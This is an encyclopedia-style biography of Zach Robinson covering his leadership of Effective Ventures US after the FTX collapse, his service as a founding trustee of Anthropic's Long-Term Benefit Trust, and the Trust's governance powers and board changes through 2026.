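# Zach Robinson: Anthropic trustee from 2023 to 2026 and chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism

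## Effective Ventures US after the FTX collapse, 2023

Zachary (Zach) Robinson has been chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism since February 2024. He was also one of the five founding trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects part of the AI company's board, and served from 2023 to January 2026. In January 2023, he took charge of Effective Ventures US to rescue the charity, which had accepted millions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in the year FTX collapsed.

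Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others most, and acts on the answers. Its followers work on causes including malaria, factory farming and the risks of advanced AI. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the movement's conferences, supports its local groups and hosts the EA Forum, a website where EA organisations publish most of their announcements and readers debate them. CEA's main funder is Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving. FTX was another major donor to EA projects, largely through its charitable arm, the FTX Foundation. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, later went to prison for fraud.

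Robinson came to Effective Ventures US from Open Philanthropy, where his last title was Chief of Staff, according to both Effective Ventures' appointment notice, *Announcing Interim CEOs of EVF*, and his Centre for Effective Altruism staff biography, *Zachary Robinson*. At Open Philanthropy he had managed communications and grantmaking teams, helped write organisation-wide policies, and looked for new causes in global health and wellbeing. Earlier he had been a consultant at Bain and Company and director of product and strategy at Ivy Research Council, a start-up now called Veris Insights.

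### What he took over

Effective Ventures (EV) is the joint name of two linked charities, EV UK and EV US, each with its own board. The umbrella organization dates from 2011, when it housed two young projects: 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. For years, both the umbrella organization and one of its projects were called the Centre for Effective Altruism. Shortly before Robinson arrived, the charities renamed themselves Effective Ventures, and the project kept the old name.

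EV was a fiscal sponsor, a charity that employs staff and receives donations for projects that are not legal entities themselves. By November 2022 it housed about a dozen projects, including CEA, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the donor-advice group Longview Philanthropy. These were all legally part of EV, though many people in the movement thought they were separate organisations. A claim arising from one project's donor was therefore a claim against the charity that housed them all.

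Neither charity had a chief executive before the crisis. Project leaders reported directly to the boards, which also took over much of the daily management after FTX failed. EV UK made Howie Lempel, then head of 80,000 Hours, its interim chief executive in mid-November 2022. EV US appointed Robinson on 30 January 2023. Its board then had three members, but only two could deal with FTX matters, because the third, Nick Beckstead, had been chief executive of the FTX Foundation. Beckstead also sat on the UK board, where he and the philosopher Will MacAskill, an unpaid adviser to the foundation's Future Fund, had stepped back from FTX matters because of their ties to the foundation.

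The boards had few staff to support them, though the projects' combined budget exceeded $100 million. EV had one in-house lawyer, who had started in July 2022 and covered the projects operating in the UK, while EV US had no full-time in-house lawyer. Robinson has given what he calls an embarrassing example of how far financial control had fallen behind. In 2022 some projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. They were in effect drawing on general funds that EV had not committed to any project, and EV had no clear procedure for a project that ran out of money.

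### The settlement and the Mintz investigation

The FTX bankruptcy estate, which was recovering money for FTX's creditors, could demand the return of donations that FTX had made to Effective Ventures (EV). In December 2023 Robinson announced that both EV charities, EV US and EV UK, had settled. Together they had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to the total they had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. *Charity Inquiry* (2024), a report by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, puts EV UK's share at $4,246,503. EV US, which Robinson ran, therefore paid about $22.5 million, or 84 per cent.

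The money came either from FTX's original gifts or from other donors who knew and supported its purpose. The projects could therefore keep raising funds and tell new donors that their gifts would not go to FTX's creditors.

EV had also commissioned the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Robinson has said EV wanted to know the facts before any lawsuit, to show the British regulator that it was acting on its own initiative, and to learn whether anyone should lose a position of influence. The lawyers held dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. They found no evidence that any EV employee, project leader or trustee had known of Bankman-Fried's criminal fraud. The legal fees for this and related work came to more than $750,000.

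That finding concerns only knowledge of the fraud. It does not settle whether anyone ignored warnings about a donor's character or failed to ask questions, and Robinson acknowledged in the settlement announcement that knowledge of crime was not the only concern. EV has not published the investigation's details, including the evidence behind the finding, because doing so might expose people who spoke in confidence and forfeit legal privilege, which protects a client's exchanges with a lawyer from disclosure to an opponent.

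In July 2024 an anonymous writer on the Forum called for an independent inquiry into how EA's leaders had handled Bankman-Fried and FTX. Robinson disagreed. He argued that people with unreported knowledge had legal and reputational reasons to keep quiet, and would talk only if the investigator promised to publish little, which would defeat the aim of restoring trust. He also expected sceptics to dismiss an investigator from inside EA, and the community to find an outsider's conclusions unconvincing. These are reasonable doubts about whether an inquiry would succeed, but they don't resolve whether EA's leaders ignored warnings.

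### The reforms, and whose they were

Much of the repair began before Robinson arrived or was done by other people, as he is careful to say. The boards had discussed reform before the collapse but had mostly not acted. EV UK began requiring new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest in October 2022, a month before FTX failed. The British trustees ringfenced the FTX money their charity held and obtained clearance from the National Crime Agency to deal with it. The two boards began clarifying their independence from each other in December 2022 and eventually set out the arrangement in a written agreement. Lempel ran the British side for most of 2023, then handed over to Rob Gledhill. Robinson's part is clearest at EV US, where he was the first chief executive, and in some business the charities shared, such as the settlement announcement.

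The financial changes were mostly ordinary good practice that EV had lacked. EV now required projects to keep a reserve and to avoid running out of money in a disorderly way. It tightened its rules on budgets, expenses and donations, and hired more experienced finance managers. EV US also changed auditors.

EV also began checking the background of anyone who gave, or seemed likely to give, more than $50,000, and it kept a list of people whose money it would refuse. Robinson doubts that these measures would have caught FTX. The screening tool relies mainly on existing legal cases and reports of misconduct, and he thinks only something like an expert financial audit would have exposed the fraud.

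New board members had to fill in forms listing investments, gifts and close relationships, and the boards asked about conflicts of interest before every vote. Robinson came to worry slightly that members were recusing themselves so readily that the boards lost useful votes.

The boards turned over completely. Beckstead and MacAskill both left in September 2023, according to the index of announcements in the EA Forum's *Effective Ventures*. Some members left because recusal kept them from contributing, and others because they were exhausted. One British trustee resigned in February 2023 after allegations of sexual misconduct, which also led EV to rewrite its harassment policies. Rebecca Kagan left the US board because she disagreed with the boards' strategy.

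Robinson was elected to the US board in April 2023, when Kagan left, and the resulting board drew criticism. One commenter on Effective Ventures' announcement pointed out that all four members were current or former Open Philanthropy employees, a poor fit for EV's role as a hub for the whole movement. Another noted that two of the four, including Robinson, worked for EV and would have to sit out some votes. A third thought speed mattered more because the board was too small for a crisis, and said it made sense to add two people at once and recruit widely afterwards. Robinson published an open call for board candidates three days later. The selection process came to give more weight to operational experience, and relatively less to philosophy and familiarity with EA.

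### Silence about FTX

EV's most criticised decision was to restrict what its staff and board members could say publicly. In November and December 2022 they needed central approval for any statement related to FTX. EV loosened the rule in late December and again in February 2023, after which they needed approval only for comments on EV's legal structure or its relationship with FTX. By late 2024 the rule covered little more than EV's legal structure and the details and legal implications of the settlement.

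The lawyers argued for silence for three reasons. The estate's lawyers were trying to recover as much as they could, and a careless remark might help them. EV also did not yet know all the facts about its own position, and it took time to work out even how much FTX money it held. Finally, because the projects shared a legal entity, a statement that CEA badly wanted to make could impose costs on a project with no interest in the subject.

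In December 2023, when Effective Ventures announced that Robinson would lead CEA, a commenter wrote that EV had "aggressively censored its staff on important topics". One person who had gone through the review process found it annoying but could not remember EV ever blocking a statement. Another said that EV had stopped several of their posts, and that they had spent tens of hours revising text until the lawyers were satisfied, then dropped at least one piece that was out of date. This person called EV's response "probably reasonable" given what the board knew, but added that similar treatment of a post about Anthropic would be upsetting.

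The critic then conceded that the restrictions might have been justified, but said EV had never explained them. The critic added that they probably affected junior staff most, who would struggle to justify a lawyer's time. Another commenter defended prior approval, arguing that no lawyer could foresee everything an employee might write.

The first-hand examples in that exchange concern FTX, so they support a narrower charge than censorship on "important topics" in general. Robinson has since conceded that the advice of EV's outside lawyers about FTX often turned out to be too broad when EV pressed them for their reasoning. He says he and his colleagues suspected at the time that the policy was too strict but were too stretched to fix it. He believes it reduced trust in EA's leaders and seriously hampered the community's efforts to understand what had happened. He remains unsure whether adopting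 it was a mistake, because it may have spared people undeserved lawsuits. Others had designed the policy, and he says he may have been wrong to mostly defer to them.

### The regulator's conclusion and Robinson's own

The Charity Commission opened a statutory inquiry into EV UK on 19 December 2022, a month after the charity had reported the FTX bankruptcy as a serious incident. It published its conclusions on 22 May 2024, finding that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" to protect the charity's assets and that there was no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over the FTX money.

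The Commission also found weaknesses. EV UK had financial policies but did not follow them or review them regularly as its income grew, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. Nobody had trained trustees or staff to recognise a conflict of interest. Two trustees also held roles at FTX's charities, and it was unclear at any given moment whom they were acting for. In its response, Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed a finding of "no wrongdoing" and quoted the second half of a sentence from the Commission's report, which says the trustees had sought to put things right at the earliest opportunity. The first half is about weaknesses in the charity and its governance.

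The inquiry covered only EV UK and did not assess EV US, the charity Robinson ran, although the two worked closely together and shared many policies. Robinson says EV made all the changes the Commission mentioned on its own initiative.

His list of failings is longer than the Commission's. EV took on projects faster than it added staff to oversee them, and it never settled how much risk it would accept, so projects that sought publicity shared legal risks with projects that avoided it. It chose outside lawyers in a hurry and learned too late how legal privilege worked across two countries. It also hired too slowly. In early 2023 one member of the crisis team left during a lull, believing the worst was over, and several new problems arose almost at once.

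Robinson also concluded that EA organisations undervalue professional experience relative to intelligence and shared values, especially in law and finance. Two people familiar with EV's troubles questioned this. They had each reviewed its major problems and found that outside experts did worse than insiders about as often as they did better. Robinson replied that he wanted more weight on expertise at the margin, and that the skill was in recognising in advance which situations called for it.

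### The end of the umbrella

When he announced the settlement, Robinson also said that every project would become independent of EV, probably within one to two years. Both boards had made the decision, and most of the projects wanted to leave. Separation would stop one project's lawsuit or bad donor from endangering the rest and give each project a board with time for it.

Robinson had also planned to leave. In October 2023 Lempel wrote in *Announcing Rob Gledhill as the new CEO of EV UK* that Robinson planned to stay until the end of January and that the search for a successor had begun. The search found no one with enough knowledge of both EA and operations, so Robinson kept the post at reduced hours after moving to CEA and passed many duties to Gledhill. He has said that separate chief executives would have been better, partly because CEA and EV could have conflicting interests over CEA's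 exit.

Giving What We Can completed its departure on 31 August 2024, and 80,000 Hours followed in 2025. CEA was the largest project and the slowest to leave. In January 2024 it expected the process to take 12 to 24 months, according to its *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures*. That May, Open Philanthropy gave EV UK $460,000 towards the cost, with a parallel grant to EV US. By 2026 CEA was the last project in EV, and its *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) reported that it now aimed to leave in early to mid-2026. When a reader asked why it should leave at all, the answer was that EV's structure required two chief executives, while CEA's new one would need only one.

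CEA seems to have become legally independent between April and late November 2026. In April its website still described it as an Effective Ventures (EV) project. By 28 November, CEA's *What is CEA?* listed an American charity and two British companies of its own and did not mention EV. The exact date is uncertain. The existence of the new entities is not enough to establish it, because the American one was already taking donations while the move was under way. Robinson had expected EV's two charities to wind down gradually and dissolve once the projects were gone. In August 2026 EV still listed trustees and a chief executive, Gledhill, for EV UK.

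## The powers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, as set up in 2023

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, while Robinson was still running Effective Ventures US. The trustees choose members of Anthropic's board, which oversees the company and appoints its chief executive. The trustees do not sit on the board.

### The problem the Trust was meant to solve

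In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect and remove the directors, and only shareholders can sue them for failing in their duties. Companies also often pay directors in stock. When Anthropic announced the Trust, it argued that these arrangements push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first.

Anthropic thought this especially risky for a company whose decisions affect people it has no dealings with. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain over what they pay or receive, but the general public has no contract to negotiate. Economists call effects on outsiders, such as pollution, externalities. Anthropic expected AI's externalities to be larger than any before, ranging from great gains in health to threats to all of humanity, and it thought laws and social norms were lagging behind the technology.

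Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so under Delaware law its directors may weigh profit against the interests of people the company affects and against a stated public purpose. Anthropic defines that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for the lasting good of humanity. In its later stock market prospectus, the company describes this balancing as a requirement, but the public cannot vote out or sue a director who neglects it. The Trust was meant to provide that accountability by electing some of the directors itself. Anthropic gave the example that the Trust could make sure the company's leaders had reason to check new models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if a rival might then get to market first.

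### How the Trust gets its power

The idea for the trust dates from 2021, when Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for its first major funding round, the Series A. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to rework the legal structure and look for members. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) describe the resulting trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They helped design it as the company's outside lawyers, so their account is well informed but not neutral.

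In 2023, at the close of its Series C funding round, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the Trust holds. The stock was worth very little as an investment, but it gives the Trust the right to elect and remove a set number of directors. Anthropic also created a board seat for investors in the Series C and later rounds to fill.

The Trust's share of the board was to grow in steps, from one of five directors to two and then three. The charter set the last step for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first, according to a passage a reader quoted in the comments on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, obtained the charter from the State of Delaware in 2024. The fundraising condition was met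 before the 2027 date, and he reported in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that the Trust would gain its second seat that July and its third in November, two and a half years before the deadline.

Anthropic said it chose the gradual approach so that it could correct an experimental design. It also said that young companies work best with few parties involved in decisions, and that outside checks matter more as a company's effects on society grow.

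Class T stock also entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain major actions. From July 2024, for example, Anthropic had to give the Trust five days' warning before a sale or transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2 per cent, though he admitted he did not know what that would cost the company. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, the charter as amended in September 2026 also requires notice before Anthropic transfers a sufficiently capable AI model.

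A Wall Street Journal report, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), says the Trust can block important decisions. Anthropic and its lawyers described only a right to receive notice. The Trust's most likely way to stop a deal is therefore through the directors it elected, as loops suggests.

The Trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which means it exists to pursue an aim rather than to manage property for named beneficiaries, as most trusts do. Its aim is the same as the company's. The trustees must use their powers to see that Anthropic balances profit against its mission and the interests of the people it affects. They can ask the company for any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse some requests, for instance to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid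 clearly unreasonable expense.

### The founding trustees

Anthropic's board chose Robinson and four other founding trustees after a year of searching and interviewing:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, was chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health organisation.
- Kanika Bahl led Evidence Action, a charity that runs low-cost health programmes in poor countries.
- Jason Matheny led the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute.
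- Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe.

Anthropic said it had looked for thoughtful trustees with strong character and a deep understanding of AI's risks and benefits. It did not explain why it chose each one, but it said it wanted the Trust to cover AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Robinson's background in charity management and grantmaking fits social enterprise best.

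Trustees serve one-year terms and can serve more than one. The sitting trustees elect their successors, but must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. Morley and colleagues present the short terms as a way for trustees to reassess one another often. Because of these terms, a trustee who falls out with the other four can lose the seat within a year.

Unlike directors paid in stock, the trustees were to have no financial interest in Anthropic, which removed one obvious reason to favour profit. The first trustees were still not fully independent, because the company they were to hold to account had picked them. But somebody had to make the first appointments, and Anthropic gave up the power to make later ones.

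### What a trustee cannot do

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected its board to make the consequential decisions and did not expect the Trust to intervene in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the 2026 prospectus expressly states that the Trust and its trustees have no authority over daily management or setting strategy.

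A trustee therefore cannot run the company, and these documents give trustees no power to approve or veto the release of a model. Trustees who thought a release was dangerous could ask for information, advise against it, and replace the directors they had elected if those directors ignored them. Robinson could not do any of this alone, because the stock belongs to the Trust and he was one of five voting trustees.

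An update to Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, the company's own rules for testing and securing more capable models, gave the Trust enough oversight to spot non-compliance. A reader pointed this out under Stein-Perlman's first article on the subject, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He welcomed this oversight but thought it much less important than control of board seats.

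### The shareholder override

That article, from May 2024, made the main objection to the Trust. Anthropic and its lawyers had disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Neither had said how large, and the trust agreement, which contains these rules, was unpublished. Stein-Perlman argued that the public evidence was consistent with a Trust that would lose its powers as soon as it displeased investors. Shareholders might never need to use the override, since the threat alone could stop trustees from opposing them. He also worried that a few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to reach the threshold easily.

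Anthropic had explained the provision the year before. It wanted a Trust that would be hard to undo when the stakes were high, but thought a new kind of institution is rarely right the first time. It expected most changes to have the trustees' agreement. The override was a "failsafe" in case the design went wrong, and the majority it required would rise as the Trust gained power.

Stein-Perlman objected to the secrecy. He could think of no good reason to withhold even the percentages unless they would make Anthropic look bad. He did not insist that the Trust be as strong as possible, and he accepted that some other group might reasonably have power over it.

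A few weeks later the charter gave him some of the numbers. It offered two ways to approve a change to the Trust's rights in the charter, and both became harder in November 2025:

| Way to approve a change | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate votes by group | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A investors' stock and of other investors' voting stock | 75% of the founders' stock, 50% of the Series A stock and 75% of other investors' voting stock |
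| One combined vote | 75% of all votes, leaving out Class T | 85% of all votes, leaving out Class T |

So until November 2025, three simple majorities were enough, as long as they included the founders. Stein-Perlman called Anthropic's talk of "sufficiently large supermajorities" odd and misleading if it referred to these rules, though he thought it might refer to the trust agreement.

The charter also required 75 per cent of the board to support such a change. On a five-person board that means four directors, so once the Trust had elected three, at least two of those three would have to vote to weaken the Trust. This protection is strong but covers only the charter. If shareholders could rewrite the trust agreement separately, they might not need the directors' support.

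Stein-Perlman found no major problem in the charter and called this a small positive update. It also counts a little against his earlier suspicion that the hidden terms must be embarrassing. He became less worried, too, about a provision in the trust agreement that lets the company, and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, enforce the Trust's terms. He had feared that it gave investors a hidden way to influence the Trust. Someone independent later told him that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the Trust breaks its own rules, though he had not verified this. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries who can sue, so someone else needs that right, but neither the company nor its investors represent the public.

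The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and the doctoral candidate Idan Reiter see the override as a strength, and defended it in a paper that Gioino (2026) covered in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. They cite Ben & Jerry's as a warning. In 2000 its parent company, Unilever, agreed to independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, Unilever lost billions in market value, and in 2022 it gave the licensee permanent rights, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried draws the same lesson from OpenAI, where the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats.

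Fried argues that guardians whom investors can remove will push the company toward their own goals but stop short of a ruinous fight. Stein-Perlman also expects the override to make trustees back down, but counts that against it. They disagree about whether it is worse for trustees to wreck a company for nothing or to give way when the danger is real. Ben & Jerry's is better evidence of the first mistake than of how to handle the second, since a dangerous AI model could harm people far beyond the company's investors. Fried says that nobody has yet tested Anthropic's arrangement under pressure.

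The OpenAI case also supports a concern that several readers raised in the comments on Stein-Perlman's article, that a board can have the legal right to act and still lose to the company's staff and leadership. If so, better terms in the trust agreement would help only up to a point.

### What the 2026 filings disclosed

Anthropic amended its charter in September 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. loops found nothing in the new version that lets other shareholders override the Trust. Converting Class T stock into ordinary shares requires the Trust's consent. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still unpublished. A separate voting agreement that might restrict whom the Trust can appoint was also unpublished.

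The prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. It confirms that Class T stock carries the power to elect and remove a majority of the board, now four of seven seats, but no economic rights and no vote on general shareholder matters. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the stock has no expiry date. Amazon and Google hold a class of stock that normally carries no votes, which weakens Stein-Perlman's original worry about them.

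The prospectus also introduced a single Class F share, owned jointly by the seven co-founders, with 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters. Employees received Class E stock, which votes on only a few questions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. His summary does not give the vote required to do so.

If he is right, the override now depends largely on insiders. Public shareholders can never hold more than 49.9 per cent of the general vote, so they cannot outvote the founders. That undercuts the defence Fried made in June, when he understood that investors had the power to remove the guardians. The founders' share of the vote lapses if the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to control Anthropic once enough founders have left.

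## Robinson's service on the Trust, his departure and what followed, 2023 to 2026

Robinson was a trustee for a little over two years. In that time the Trust elected two directors to Anthropic's board, Jay Kreps in May 2024 and Reed Hastings in May 2025.

### The directors he helped elect

The Trust lost two of its five founding members within eight months of its announcement. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluated advanced models. Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl and Robinson remained, and no one joined them for more than a year.

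Kreps co-founded Confluent, a data software company, and was its chief executive at the time. When Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed him, it also said that Luke Muehlhauser was leaving the board to focus on his job at Open Philanthropy, Robinson's former employer. The news came within days of an article in which Zach Stein-Perlman asked whether the Trust was powerless. One reader was about 75 per cent confident that Anthropic had timed the announcement to blunt the criticism, but guessed that the appointment had been in preparation for some time.

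Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined a year later. In June 2025 the trustees chose Richard Fontaine as the fourth member of the Trust. Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and had worked at the National Security Council, in the State Department and in Congress. Anthropic presented the choice as a response to AI's growing importance for national security. The Trust had lost its main expert in that field when Matheny left.

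Going by these dates, Robinson was one of three trustees when the Trust elected each director, so his vote probably counted for more than it would have among the five trustees originally planned. Shah later said that Robinson and Bahl had helped build the Trust "from the ground up", including by appointing Kreps and Hastings. This seems to be the most specific public account of what Robinson did as a trustee, but it credits two people jointly and comes from a colleague's farewell tribute.

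The Trust does not publish its votes or deliberations and, as loops points out, has no duty to make public filings. The public therefore does not know whom Robinson proposed as a director, how he voted, or whether he ever opposed something Anthropic wanted to do.

### The objection to holding both posts

Effective Ventures announced on the EA Forum in December 2023 that Robinson would lead CEA. One commenter welcomed the choice but worried that people in EA might find it harder to speak out against Anthropic if the head of CEA sat on its Trust.

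The same commenter, who disclosed living with two Anthropic employees, guessed that the drawback was worth accepting for a chief executive of Robinson's calibre, but called it meaningful and said people should keep track of it. They wrote that CEA's chief executive would ideally have weaker ties to both Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, and were more confident of this for Anthropic.

A second commenter illustrated how the pressure might work with the case of Helen Toner, who had been a director of OpenAI while working at a Georgetown University research centre. She had co-written a paper that mildly criticised the company, and the commenter said this criticism was going to be used as leverage to force her off OpenAI's board. Had Toner foreseen this, the paper might have read quite differently, and a research centre whose staff held no such position would not have faced the problem. By the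 same logic, CEA might restrain its staff to protect its leader's position at Anthropic. A third commenter wanted EA organisations to try very hard to avoid entanglements with AI companies, however well-intentioned they seemed.

The comparison with Toner is imperfect. Robinson was never a director, and his fellow trustees, not Anthropic's management, decided whether he kept his seat. He also owned no shares in the company, and Anthropic has since said that it pays trustees only for their time and service. But the objection did not depend on money, because a junior employee at CEA, or someone hoping for its support, could hesitate to criticize a company that its chief executive helped oversee, even if Robinson would not have minded.

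People continued to criticise Anthropic on the Forum, which CEA runs, while Robinson held both roles. One post accused the company of being less than candid about its links to EA, and listed his trusteeship as one of them. His dual role didn't silence public critics, but it's impossible to know how many critical posts people decided not to write.

A published recusal policy for decisions involving Anthropic could have answered part of the concern, but neither Robinson nor CEA appears to have issued one. Effective Ventures did report that Robinson, who was on the US board that formally chose CEA's chief executive, recused himself from the whole process that led to his own hiring. Robinson told a reader in the Forum discussion that he planned to write about his views, but he does not seem to have replied there to the objection about Anthropic.

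### Leaving the Trust

On 21 January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced, without giving a reason, that Robinson and Bahl had "concluded their terms as Trustees". Trustees serve one-year terms, so the wording could mean that either of them chose not to continue, that the other trustees did not re-elect them, or that there was an earlier agreement about how long they would stay.

Robinson said he still admired the commitment of Anthropic's leaders and trustees to safety and public benefit, and had been "impressed by the degree to which that commitment has endured" as the company grew. He added that he was grateful Anthropic was still led by people who cared deeply about its mission. Bahl also praised how seriously the leadership took safety.

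Robinson's judgement carries some weight because he had seen the company from a position that few outsiders share. But he gave no examples, and his comments appeared in a company announcement that also included thanks from Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. People rarely air disagreements in such statements. His words are good evidence that he left on friendly terms, but weaker evidence of how Anthropic behaved when safety and profit conflicted.

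### The trustees who came after

The same announcement introduced Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He had also helped lead a California working group on advanced AI models. Cuéllar joined Shah and Fontaine on the Trust, which still had two empty seats.

Ben Bernanke filled one of them in July 2026. He chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 and shared the Nobel Prize in economics in 2022. Anthropic said he would also advise on its research into AI's effects on the economy.

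Cuéllar left in August, after about seven months, to become Anthropic's first global affairs officer, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). His move exposed a gap in the Trust's protections. A ban on holding shares removes one reason for a trustee to please the company, but the prospect of a senior job there can be another. Nothing public suggests that this prospect influenced Cuéllar's decisions as a trustee.

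In October the Trust added Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating. He had been Harvard's dean of science and, until that month, had advised its Faculty of Arts and Sciences on AI, helping staff and students get access to AI models, including Anthropic's Claude. The trustees were then Shah, Fontaine, Bernanke and Stubbs, with one place still open (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

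Shah, the only founding trustee left, was once a managing director at GiveWell, a charity evaluator with close ties to EA, but since Robinson left, nobody on the Trust has led an EA organisation. The newer members come from national security, law, economics and physics, and none has Christiano's background in technical AI safety research. Mowshowitz concluded in October 2026 that the Trust still looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The change in membership fits his description, though a trustee does not need to be a safety researcher to choose directors who take the risks seriously.

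### When the Trust gained its majority

Going by Anthropic's announcements, directors chosen by the Trust became a majority of the board about three months after Robinson left. When he left, the board had five members. The Trust was known to have chosen two of them, Kreps and Hastings. The others were chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela, and Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital.

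Chris Liddell joined the board on 13 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026). He had been chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and a deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term. In April the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic then said that Trust-appointed directors "now make up a majority of the Board".

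A majority of the seven directors is four, but Anthropic had publicly credited the Trust with choosing only three: Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. By elimination, loops inferred that the fourth must be Liddell, whose appointment announcement did not say who had chosen him. Anthropic may instead have been counting Daniela Amodei. If she already held a Trust seat in January, the Trust would have had three of five directors before Robinson left. Anthropic's use of the word "now" makes this less likely, and loops lists her among the directors elected by common shareholders.

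The Trust may have been entitled to choose a majority of the board much earlier. Under the charter that Stein-Perlman obtained, it was due to choose three of five directors from November 2024. When Robinson left fourteen months later, it had publicly chosen two. Anthropic may have amended the schedule, or the trustees may have been slow to use their power. If they were slow, that is a fair criticism of the Trust in Robinson's time, when for months he was one of only three people who could have acted.

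Anthropic kept its 2023 public promise that the Trust would elect a majority within four years. But that majority was in office for only about five weeks, because Kreps resigned on 22 May 2026. loops presumes that he had a conflict of interest.

### Three against three

In early October 2026 the Trust still had not replaced Kreps. loops set out the board as follows:

| Who elects the directors | Seats | Directors in early October 2026 |
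| --- | --- | --- |
| Common shareholders | 2 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei |
| Investors holding voting preferred stock | 1 | Yasmin Razavi |
| The Trust | 4 | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan, one vacancy |

The Trust could therefore elect four of the seven directors, but only three directors it had elected were in office, alongside three elected by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. If the Trust's three directors had voted against the shareholders' three, Dario Amodei, as chief executive, would have decided the outcome.

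Directors don't have to vote in blocs, and those the Trust chose might well side with management or disagree with one another. But the vacancy mattered most in the kind of dispute Anthropic created the Trust for. The trustees could have ended the deadlock by electing one more director, as loops urged.

### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. The Trust kept its right to elect four of the seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) dates that right to February 2026. One of the four seats now requires additional approval.

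The larger change was to the other three seats. Investors with preferred stock previously elected one of those directors, but shareholders now elect all three in the general vote. The co-founders' special share holds a majority in that vote, so they can fill the seats without anyone else's support. If every seat were filled, directors chosen by the Trust would outnumber those chosen by the founders four to three, but one empty Trust seat would make the two groups equal.

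The Trust's control of most board seats also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. Controlled companies do not need an independent committee to nominate directors, and Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The trustees must notify the same committee before they appoint a new trustee, so a senior executive learns beforehand who may join the body that oversees the company.

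Directors on the Trust's side of the board hold several of the main oversight roles. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, and Hastings is the lead independent director. Once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, and directors will serve three-year terms. Companies once commonly used this arrangement to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer could not replace the whole board in a single year.

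## Leading the Centre for Effective Altruism, and his views on AI risk, 2024 to 2026

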